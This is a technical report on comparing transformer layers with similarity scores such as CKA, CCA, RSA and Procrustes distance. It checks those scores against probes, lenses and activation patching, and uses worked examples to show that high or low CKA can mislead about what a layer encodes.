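# Comparing transformer layers with similarity measures and checking the results against readouts

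## Layers, similarity scores and readouts

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers compare activations between layers and between models to learn at what depth a model computes something, which layers could be removed without much harm, or whether two separately trained models have learned the same solution. They usually do this with a similarity score, a single number computed from the activations of two layers. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

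Unlike similarity measures, readouts extract something specific from one layer, such as the grammatical number of a subject or the word the model would predict if it stopped there. This report examines whether a high similarity score between two layers indicates that their readouts would agree, and whether a low score indicates that the model computed something between them.

Researchers compared systems in this way before transformers existed. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice through cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Typically, researchers present the same stimuli to two systems (two people, a monkey and a human, a brain and a network) and measure how similar the internal structure of their responses is.

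### The residual stream and the activation matrix

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. A standard block then has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out normalization, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after block $\ell$ as

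$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Unrolled to the bottom of the stack, this becomes

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. The states after blocks 11 and 12 differ by exactly two summands, both added by block 12. If these two vectors are short compared with the total, most similarity scores between the two layers will be high, even if block 12's addition matters a lot to the output.

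To compare layers, a researcher runs $n$ inputs through the model and records one layer's activations in an $n \times p$ matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per feature. A second layer, or a layer of another model, gives $Y$. Matching rows of $X$ and $Y$ must come from the same input, but the columns need not correspond, and the matrices may have different widths. For an image classifier, each row represents an image, while for a transformer, a researcher can give every token its own row or first reduce each sequence to one vector (pooling).

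### Linear CKA, step by step

The columns of $X$ and $Y$ have no natural correspondence, so comparing them one by one is awkward. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by measuring how similar every pair of *inputs* is within each layer, and then comparing the two resulting tables of similarities.

In a toy example, four sentences cover the combinations of two properties, number (plural or singular) and tense (past or present). Layer $X$ has one feature per property, with raw rows $(2,2), (2,0), (0,2), (0,0)$. Layer $Y$ has the same features, but the tense values are three times as large, giving raw rows $(2,6), (2,0), (0,6), (0,0)$.

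Centering comes first. Subtracting each column's mean leaves

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3\\ 1 & -3\\ -1 & 3\\ -1 & -3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Next come the Gram matrices, which hold the inner product of every pair of rows:

$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\ 0&2&-2&0\\ 0&-2&2&0\\ -2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10&-8&8&-10\\ -8&10&-10&8\\ 8&-10&10&-8\\ -10&8&-8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

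In $K$, the plural past sentence (first row) is unrelated to both the sentence that differs only in tense and the one that differs only in number. In $L$, it is strongly opposed to the first and close to the second, because tense has much more influence than number.

Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, 160. This number depends on the overall size of the activations, so the last step divides it by the Frobenius norm of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here $\|K\|_F = \sqrt{32}$ and $\|L\|_F = \sqrt{1312}$, so CKA is $160/\sqrt{32 \cdot 1312} \approx 0.78$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices, treated as long vectors, and it lies between 0 and 1.

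There is a shortcut through the features. Because

$$\langle K, L\rangle = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2,$$

and the same identity holds for each matrix with itself, linear CKA equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

In the toy case, $Y^\top X$ is a $2\times 2$ matrix with 4 and 12 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries again sum to $16 + 144 = 160$. Without this shortcut, Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of transformer layers on 75,804 tokens would have required Gram matrices with over five billion entries each.

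The numerator divided by $(n-1)^2$ is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which began as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Its plain estimate is too high when there are few rows and many features, so some researchers use a debiased version of CKA. RBF CKA replaces the inner product of two rows with a kernel, $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, that decreases with the distance between them. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how much weight small distances get relative to large ones.

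### The other scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the features of $X$ and a weighted sum of the features of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. Its relation to CKA becomes clear once one splits each centered matrix into principal components. Let $u_X^i$ be the pattern of the $i$-th component over the inputs, and $\lambda_X^i$ the corresponding eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, which is proportional to the variance that the component explains. Kornblith and colleagues show that

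$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

Mean squared CCA is the same double sum without the $\lambda$'s, divided by the number of features in the narrower layer. CCA therefore gives low-variance components as much weight as high-variance ones, while CKA gives them very little.

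Two variants of CCA fall between these extremes. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) runs CCA on only the largest principal components, usually enough of them to explain 99 percent of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages all the canonical correlations, weighting each by how much of the original activations it accounts for. Linear regression can also serve as a similarity score. It predicts every feature of one layer from the features of the other, and the score is the fraction of variance explained, so it depends on which layer is used to predict the other.

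Procrustes distance is the error that remains after rotating (and if necessary reflecting) one layer onto the other as well as possible, $\min_Q \|XQ - Y\|_F$ over orthogonal matrices $Q$. Lower values mean more similar layers.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. It tabulates the distances between each system's representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two systems' tables, often by rank. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), RSA differs from CKA mainly in using Euclidean distances instead of dot products, and adding a centering step to RSA makes the two equivalent.

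Cosine similarity is the simplest of these measures. It is the cosine between an input's vectors in two layers, averaged over inputs. It assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both layers. This is a plausible working assumption within one model, because the layers share a residual stream, but it has no basis between two models unless one aligns them first.

### What leaves each score unchanged

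Every similarity score ignores some differences between layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies measures by which differences they ignore, called their invariances. The table below follows this survey and Kornblith and colleagues for the scores they cover. The rows for cosine similarity and distance-based RSA follow directly from the definitions. "Yes" means applying the transformation to either layer separately does not change the score.

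| Score | Rotation or reflection | One scale factor for all features | Any invertible linear map | Adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RBF CKA | yes | yes, if the bandwidth follows the median distance | no | yes |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace | yes |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | yes |
| Linear regression | yes | yes | only for the predicting layer | yes |
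| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | no |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cosine similarity | no | yes | no | no |

Some entries depend on preprocessing. For example, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses a Procrustes score on matrices that are centered and scaled to unit norm, which changes the Procrustes entries for a common scale factor and for an added constant vector to "yes". The RSA entries depend on the measure of similarity between inputs. The original version uses Pearson correlation for this measure, and Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive to rotation.

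The column on invertible linear maps is contested. Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, argued that a score should not change under such maps because the network's next linear layer could undo them without changing the output. This is a reasonable argument about what a network could compute, but Kornblith and colleagues responded with a short theorem about what can be measured.

Suppose a researcher records a layer's 4,096 features on 500 inputs, giving a matrix $X$ with one row per input. The 500 rows will normally be linearly independent. Let $Y$ be any other matrix of the same shape with independent rows, even one filled with random numbers. We can add rows to $X$ and $Y$ to make invertible $4096 \times 4096$ matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $XA = Y$. A score $s$ that does not change under invertible linear maps must therefore give $s(X,Z) =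 s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every third layer $Z$, so the trained layer and the random numbers get the same score. Language model comparisons often have fewer inputs than features when each row is a whole prompt.

The second objection to scores like CCA is that they ignore the size of a direction, which carries information because of how networks train. Gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large principal components. CKA takes size into account, but as a result the largest directions determine the score.

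### The layer-matching test of 2019

Much of CKA's popularity comes from one experiment in the same paper. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (CNNs, a design for images) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The networks had the same ten-layer architecture and differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They repeated the test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers that alternate between attention and feed-forward (MLP) computation. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly. For the transformers, activations were taken after the residual addition.

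| Measure | CNNs | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalization) | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 of median distance | 80.6 | 76.2 |
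| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |

Linear CKA's reputation comes from the results in the left column. In the right column, taken from the appendix, linear CKA did worse than both versions of plain CCA on the residual stream of a transformer. The ranking also depended on where in the sublayer the activations came from. After the channel-wise scaling step, linear CKA matched 95.6 percent and CCA 85 to 88 percent. The transformer test used tens of thousands of tokens as rows, so features did not outnumber examples and the theorem did not apply to CCA there.

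Passing this test shows only that a similarity score can match layers by depth across random initializations. A score could pass without being sensitive to any particular variable a researcher has in mind.

The paper also contains an early check of CKA against a readout. When the group made a CNN eight times deeper by repeating its layers, test accuracy fell from 93.9 percent for the ten-layer version to 91.3 percent, and more than half of the deeper network's layers had high CKA similarity to its last one. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on each layer to predict the image class, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Both results suggested that the upper layers added little. This was an easy test, because the classifiers predicted the same class label that the network had learned to output.

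### Readouts and interventions

That classifier was a linear probe, which predicts a chosen variable $y$ from a layer's activations $h$ through $\hat y = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ is the identity for regression and typically a softmax for classification. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples while the model stays frozen. High accuracy on new examples means that the variable is linearly accessible in that layer but, as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it. A flexible probe can also succeed through its own capacity to learn the task. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

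The logit lens needs no labels. A language model ends with a normalization step and an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which together turn the final residual stream into a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied this output layer to intermediate states of GPT-2:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, which amounts to setting all later updates to zero. On GPT-2, the resulting predictions converged fairly steadily to the model's final answer. The method does much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B,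 the average predictions of most layers diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits.

They traced part of the trouble to drift: the same feature may have a different form at different depths, while the output layer fits only the last one. Their tuned lens therefore inserts a learned affine map for each layer,

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell),$$

and trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded distribution comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. This gives much lower perplexity (better next-token predictions) at every depth. The target has a drawback, though. A lens trained to reproduce the final answer can pass over intermediate steps, and Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens does so more than the logit lens.

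Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, joining the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another. If a simple affine map between the two parts preserves nearly all of the performance, the upper layers can evidently use the lower layers' output. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens as stitching within one model, from an intermediate layer directly to the output.

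Activation patching is a causal test because, unlike these methods, it changes what the original model computes on a given input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting selected activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the model uses the information about the landmark that those activations carry.

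Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original ones are necessary. The two tests can give different results when the output requires two components together, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour but restoring only one does not recover it.

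### One score for two matrices, one answer for one variable

A similarity score compares two whole activation matrices and returns a single value, while a readout tests one matrix for a variable that the researcher has named in advance. The two methods can give very different results. In the toy case, suppose layer $Y$ encodes grammatical number at its original size and tense at ten times that size, and a third layer $Z$ encodes only tense. A linear probe for number classifies all four sentences correctly from $Y$ but performs at chance on $Z$, even though linear CKA between $Y$ and $Z$ is 0.99995. Linear CKA with the original layer $X$ is 0.714 for $Y$ and 0.707 for $Z$.

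The gap arises because CKA and linear probes have different invariances. An unregularized linear probe does equally well on $X$ and on $XA$ for any invertible $A$, because its weights can absorb the change, whereas CKA may shift considerably. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a similarity measure's invariances implicitly fix the family of predictors through which it compares two layers. CCA, like the probe, is invariant to invertible linear maps, but it also reduces all directions to one number, and it gives $Y$ and $Z$ a perfect score of 1 because everything in the narrower layer has a counterpart in the wider one. CKA can be interpreted as an average over many possible linear readouts, and that average can stay high even when the one variable of interest is missing.

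## Mathematical results on what CKA shares with a linear readout

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derived exactly how CKA averages over linear readouts, including the weight of each readout in the average.

### From one readout to CKA

Take $n$ inputs, two centered activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, and a target $z$. The target is a list of $n$ numbers that someone wants to predict, for example $+1$ for each plural sentence and $-1$ for each singular one. Harvey and colleagues choose the decoder weights $w$ for layer $X$ by maximizing

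$$\frac{1}{n}\, z^\top X w \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\, w^\top G(X)\, w, \qquad G(X) = \alpha C_X + \beta I,$$

where $C_X = X^\top X/n$ is the covariance of the features. The first term rewards a readout $Xw$ that lines up with the target. The second penalizes large outputs (through $\alpha$) and large weights (through $\beta$). Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^* = \frac{1}{n} G(X)^{-1} X^\top z$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ridge regression, the usual regularized linear probe for a numerical variable, and $\beta$ is its regularization strength.

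The decoded signal is then $Xw^* = K_X z$, with $K_X = \frac{1}{n} X G(X)^{-1} X^\top$. Doing the same for $Y$ gives weights $v^*$ and a signal $K_Y z$, and the inner product of the two signals measures how far the decoders agree about this one target:

$$\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle = z^\top K_X K_Y z.$$

To cover many targets, Harvey and colleagues treat $z$ as random and take the average. Only the matrix $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ affects the result. If the entries of $z$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance, that matrix is the identity and the average is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)$, the entry-by-entry inner product of the two matrices. Now set $\alpha = 0$. $K_X$ becomes $XX^\top/(n\beta)$, which is the Gram matrix up to a constant, and normalizing gives

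$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\langle Xw^*, Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\langle Yv^*, Yv^*\rangle}} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\|K_X\|_F\,\|K_Y\|_F} = \mathrm{CKA}(X,Y).$$

Flipping a coin for each input produces a target with the statistics this average requires, so CKA measures, among other things, how well two decoders agree when they are fitted to random labels like those in Hewitt and Liang's control for probes. The average gives grammatical number no more weight than an arbitrary split of the sentences. In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues replace the identity matrix with a covariance that gives more weight to targets that vary smoothly over the inputs, but standard CKA does not.

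CKA's decoder uses $\alpha = 0$, so each weight is proportional to the covariance between one feature and the target. Ridge regression gives the same weights, up to scale, as its regularization strength goes to infinity. The decoded signal is proportional to $XX^\top z$, so the decoder amplifies directions that already have high variance. A mildly regularized probe first divides by the feature covariance, so it can recover a variable encoded in low-variance directions. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ this division is complete, and the same normalized average equals mean squared CCA for layers of equal width with invertible covariances. CKA and CCA thus correspond to opposite extremes of regularization, and a lightly regularized probe is closer to CCA. These results cover linear regression; Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers to future work.

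### A worked example with three signs

Let eight inputs cover all combinations of three signs $a$, $b$ and $c$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $a$ be the answer to the task. Each sign averages to zero over the eight inputs and is uncorrelated with the other two.

One pair of layers is $(3b)$ and $(3b, a)$. The second layer has the large feature of the first, $3b$, and also the answer, $a$. The other pair is $(a, 3b)$ and $(a, 3c)$, which share the answer but have different large features.

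Eight inputs allow seven uncorrelated centered targets: the three signs and their products $ab$, $ac$, $bc$ and $abc$. Scaled to unit length, these targets form a basis, and $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$ is the sum of their single-target scores. With $\beta = 1$, each $K$ multiplies each of these targets by a number, so a target's score is the product of its two multipliers.

| Target | $(3b)$ | $(3b,a)$ | Score, first pair | $(a,3b)$ | $(a,3c)$ | Score, second pair |
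|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (the answer) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 9 | 9 | 81 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| each of the four products | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 81 | | | 1 |

The Frobenius norm of each $K$ is the root of the sum of its squared multipliers: 9 for $(3b)$ and $\sqrt{82}$ for the other three layers. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{first}} = \frac{81}{9\sqrt{82}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.994, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{second}} = \frac{1}{82} \approx 0.012.$$

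In the first pair, the two layers have nearly identical representations according to CKA, but a probe for $a$ has chance accuracy on the first layer and perfect accuracy on the second. The single-target score for $a$ is 0 because the decoder on the first layer outputs zero for every input. In the second pair, a probe recovers $a$ perfectly from both layers. The two decoded signals for $a$ are identical, so their cosine is 1, but this agreement contributes only 1/82 to CKA. In both cases, using CKA to judge whether the layers share $a$ would lead to the wrong conclusion.

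Removing the variance weighting helps only partly. CCA's penalty sets every nonzero multiplier to 1, so the normalized average is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The first pair still scores higher, although it does not share the answer, because the answer is only one of several targets in the average.

A researcher who has a specific variable in mind can compute $z^\top K_X K_Y z$ for that variable instead of the average. Harvey and colleagues suggest this for comparisons driven by a specific hypothesis. They also show how to find the targets on which two layers agree most and least. The scores for these targets are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac12(K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)$, and the smallest can be negative. For example, suppose each layer has a single feature of unit length and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. CKA is then 0.25, but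 the score for one target is $-0.125$, so the signals decoded from the two layers point in partly opposite directions.

### How much can vanish at a given score

The first pair is an instance of a general formula. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ again be the eigenvalues of a layer's centered Gram matrix. Deleting principal component $k$ leaves a layer whose CKA with the original is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}.$$

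In the example, the eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1, so deleting the smaller component gives a CKA of $\sqrt{81/82}$, the 0.994 found above. By the same formula, CKA can still be 0.99 after a component has been completely removed, if its eigenvalue was up to 14 percent of $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$. For a CKA of 0.9, the limit is 44 percent.

Deleting a component can leave CKA close to 1 even when all components have equal variance. CKA is 0.995 after one of 100 such components is deleted, and 0.9995 after one of 1,000. When variances are unequal, deleting a variable with a small amplitude changes CKA even less. This imbalance occurs in trained networks, where easily learned features can take up most of the variance.

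Procrustes distance is somewhat stricter. Harvey and colleagues scale the matrices $K_X$ and $K_Y$ to unit trace and compare the Procrustes distance $P$ between the correspondingly normalized layers with the average decoding distance $D$, the root of the mean squared distance between the two decoded signals. They prove that

$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R},$$

where $R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$, roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the two matrices is spread. A small Procrustes distance forces a small average decoding distance. The converse holds only when $R$ is small, so two layers can differ slightly in a great many directions and be far apart by Procrustes while their decoders agree closely on average.

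For the first pair of sign layers, $R$ is 2, the Procrustes distance $P$ is 0.32 and the average decoding distance $D$ is 0.14. Both distances have a maximum of about 1.41. Procrustes distance therefore responds more strongly to the missing answer than the average decoding distance does, but it does not show that the missing information is the answer.

### Why neighbouring layers score high by default

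Because the residual stream is a running sum, a later layer is $Y = X + U$, where $U$ is the centered total of the updates in between. Let $K_X = XX^\top$ now stand for the plain Gram matrix. The Gram matrix of the later layer is

$$K_Y = K_X + E, \qquad E = XU^\top + UX^\top + UU^\top.$$

Part of $E$ may be proportional to $K_X$. Call that part $\varepsilon K_X$ and the remainder $E_\perp$. Since CKA is the cosine between $K_X$ and $K_X + E$,

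$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, X+U) = \left(1 + \frac{\|E_\perp\|_F^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2\,\|K_X\|_F^2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx\; 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|E_\perp\|_F^2}{\|K_X\|_F^2}.$$

The approximation holds for small updates. CKA stays high because its drop scales with the square of the relative change in the Gram matrix, so an update that changes the matrix by a tenth of its norm lowers CKA by about 0.005.

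There is also a guaranteed minimum. Let $\sigma_1$ be the largest singular value of $X$, which measures the size of its largest principal component, and let $r = \|U\|_F/\sigma_1$. Each of the two cross terms in $E$ has norm at most $\sigma_1\|U\|_F$, and $\|K_X\|_F$ is at least $\sigma_1^2$, so $\|E\|_F/\|K_X\|_F \le 2r + r^2$. As long as $2r + r^2 < 1$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, X+U) \ge \sqrt{1 - (2r + r^2)^2}.$$

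At $r = 0.1$ the lower bound is 0.977, so no update of that size can reduce CKA below this value, whether the update contains the answer to the task or random noise.

The first sign pair is such an update. The stream holds $(3b, 0)$, and a block adds $(0, a)$, perhaps because an attention head has copied $a$ from another token position. The update is a third as large as the stream. Because it goes into an unused coordinate, both cross terms vanish and only $UU^\top$ remains, which lowers CKA by about $\frac12 r^4 \approx 0.006$.

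If the block instead adds $a$ to the coordinate that already holds $3b$, the later layer has the single feature $3b + a$, and CKA falls to 0.90. A linear readout now has much more trouble recovering $a$ than after the first update. The feature takes the values $-4$, $-2$, $2$ and $4$ with $a$ alternating between $-1$ and $+1$, so no single threshold classifies more than 75 percent of the inputs correctly. Both updates have the same size and content, but the one that makes $a$ perfectly readable lowers CKA less. Pure noise can lower CKA as much as the second update does. If the stream has equal variance in all directions and there are many more inputs than features, independent noise of relative size $r$ gives a CKA of about $1/(1+r^2)$, which is also 0.90 for $r = 1/3$.

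The total $U$ usually grows with the number of blocks between two layers, so a layer map tends to have high scores near the diagonal and lower scores further away, whatever the blocks compute. A high score between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that the later block is redundant. A sharp drop shows that the updates rearranged the distances between inputs, which could mean a new computation or a large change in something irrelevant.

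### Same function, different representations

The sign examples fix one variable, but one can also fix a network's entire input–output function and ask how far its hidden layer can vary. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer this completely for a two-layer linear network, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden layer is $h = W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. The hidden layer changes from $h$ to $Qh$, and unless $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a common scale factor, the hidden layer's Gram matrix will generally change by more than a scale factor.

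The hidden representations can vary further when some input directions are irrelevant to the task, because the first layer can pass those directions into the hidden layer as long as the second cancels them. Braun and colleagues derive equations for all the optimal solutions and find that most of them allow almost any hidden geometry. For a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they chose an optimal solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

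This freedom also affects similarity scores. Braun and colleagues moved two networks at random through the set of optimal solutions and tracked their RSA correlation. It fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks came from the unconstrained part of that set, even when both computed the same function. When they used linear regression as the score, the variance explained depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. They did not test CKA, but it starts from the same Gram matrix as their RSA, so the RSA result also applies to CKA. In the toy case, $(a, 3b)$ and $(3a, b)$ support the same outputs once the readout weights are rescaled, but their CKA is $18/82 \approx 0.22$.

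The converse is easier to prove. Two networks with the same $W_1$ but different $W_2$ have identical hidden layers, and therefore a CKA of exactly 1, but can compute different functions.

Among networks that compute the same function, two narrow families of solutions each have a Gram matrix determined by the training data alone. One family minimizes the combined size of the hidden activations and the readout weights, and the other minimizes the size of all the weights. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights selects these families, while good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Weight noise has this effect because the expected extra loss it causes grows with $\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$, which the first family minimizes. The two families have different Gram matrices, however, unless the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two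 networks can therefore compute the same function, each have a Gram matrix fixed by the training data, and still have a CKA below 1.

A full characterization of this kind is not feasible for nonlinear networks, so the evidence for them is numerical. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units and ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) on handwritten digits. They then optimized its hidden activations on 1,024 training images to resemble a picture of two elephants, while keeping every predicted label in the training set unchanged. The theory describes which solutions exist, regardless of how a network might reach them. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends towards the constrained solutions, as it did in the digit network before the activations were altered, so trained networks probably vary less than the full set of solutions would allow.

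Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, reach a related negative result through duplicated features. Suppose one network has a single copy of two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. A second has $M$ copies of $f_1$ and divides the original outgoing weight equally among them. The function is the same, but $f_1$ now counts $M$ times in the Gram matrix. They prove that the RSA score stays bounded below 1 as $M$ grows, and note that linear CKA is sensitive to duplication in the same way. When the two features are centered, uncorrelated and equally large, CKA in this construction approaches $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. If each network duplicates a different one of the two features, it becomes

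$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1},$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Both networks still compute the same function, and an unregularized linear probe does equally well on either.

The main theorems of the same paper support the opposite conclusion. They formalize the idea that harder tasks have fewer distinct solutions. If two networks have no redundant units and the task makes use of each unit's nonlinearity, a linear match between the networks at adjacent layers implies that their individual units also match. Removing duplicates and giving every remaining feature equal weight then makes the corrected CKA equal to 1. Yamins and Nayebi leave open, for future work, whether trained networks are close enough to this minimal form.

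They also prove that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes alignment after rescaling, as measured by the total error over all features. In the first sign pair, however, the best alignment leaves about a tenth of the second layer's variance unexplained, and that tenth encodes the answer.

### Similarity defined by information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* argues that representational similarity does imply functional similarity. The proof is sound, but it depends on a definition much stricter than a high CKA score. Two layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are representationally similar, in this sense, if each contains everything the other does about the input $x$:

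$$I(x; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(x; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, anyone who has one layer learns nothing more about the input from the other, so either is as good as the other for reconstructing it. Functional similarity for a task $y$ has the same definition with $y$ in place of $x$. If the input determines $y$, processing the input cannot create information about $y$ that was not already there, so two layers that are equally informative about $x$ must be equally informative about $y$. The implication runs one way only. Layers can be equally informative about a task while discarding different irrelevant details.

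A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees more than this definition requires. The two Gram matrices are then proportional, so one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on the recorded inputs, and every linear readout carries over. This argument fails below 1, so a high CKA cannot replace the definition. For example, the layers $(3b)$ and $(3b, a)$ have a CKA of 0.994, yet half of the second layer's information, one bit about the input, is missing from the first. A low CKA is also unreliable evidence of a difference, since $(a, 3b)$ and $(3a, b)$ have a CKA of 0.22 but determine each other completely.

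The definition also assumes a reader of unlimited ability. The layers $(3b, ab)$ and $(3b, a)$ contain the same information, since multiplying the sign of $b$ by $ab$ gives $a$, so they meet the strict definition. Their CKA is also high, at $81/82 \approx 0.988$. But a linear classifier gets $a$ right every time from the second layer and at most 75 percent of the time from the first, because recovering $a$ from the first requires multiplying $b$ by $ab$.

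This matters within a single network because each layer's full state, across all token positions, determines the next layer, which therefore cannot contain new information about the input. As depth increases, a probe usually detects information becoming linearly accessible or moving to the token position the probe uses. To deal with this, the paper replaces mutual information with usable information, the reduction in prediction error available to a specified family of predictors, such as linear ones. Its earlier conclusions then hold only when the predictor families for the different tasks are compatible. They cover a probe for $a$ if the researcher has shown that linear predictors can extract the same information from both layers, which a CKA of 0.99 does not establish.

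### Matching decoding does not imply matching encoding

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* argues that two layers could support identical linear readouts for every variable and still be organized very differently inside. A minimal example is a layer with units $(a, b)$ and another with units $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\big)$. The second layer is a rotation of the first, so CKA is exactly 1 and every linear readout carries over. But each unit in the first layer responds to one variable, while each unit in the second responds to both.

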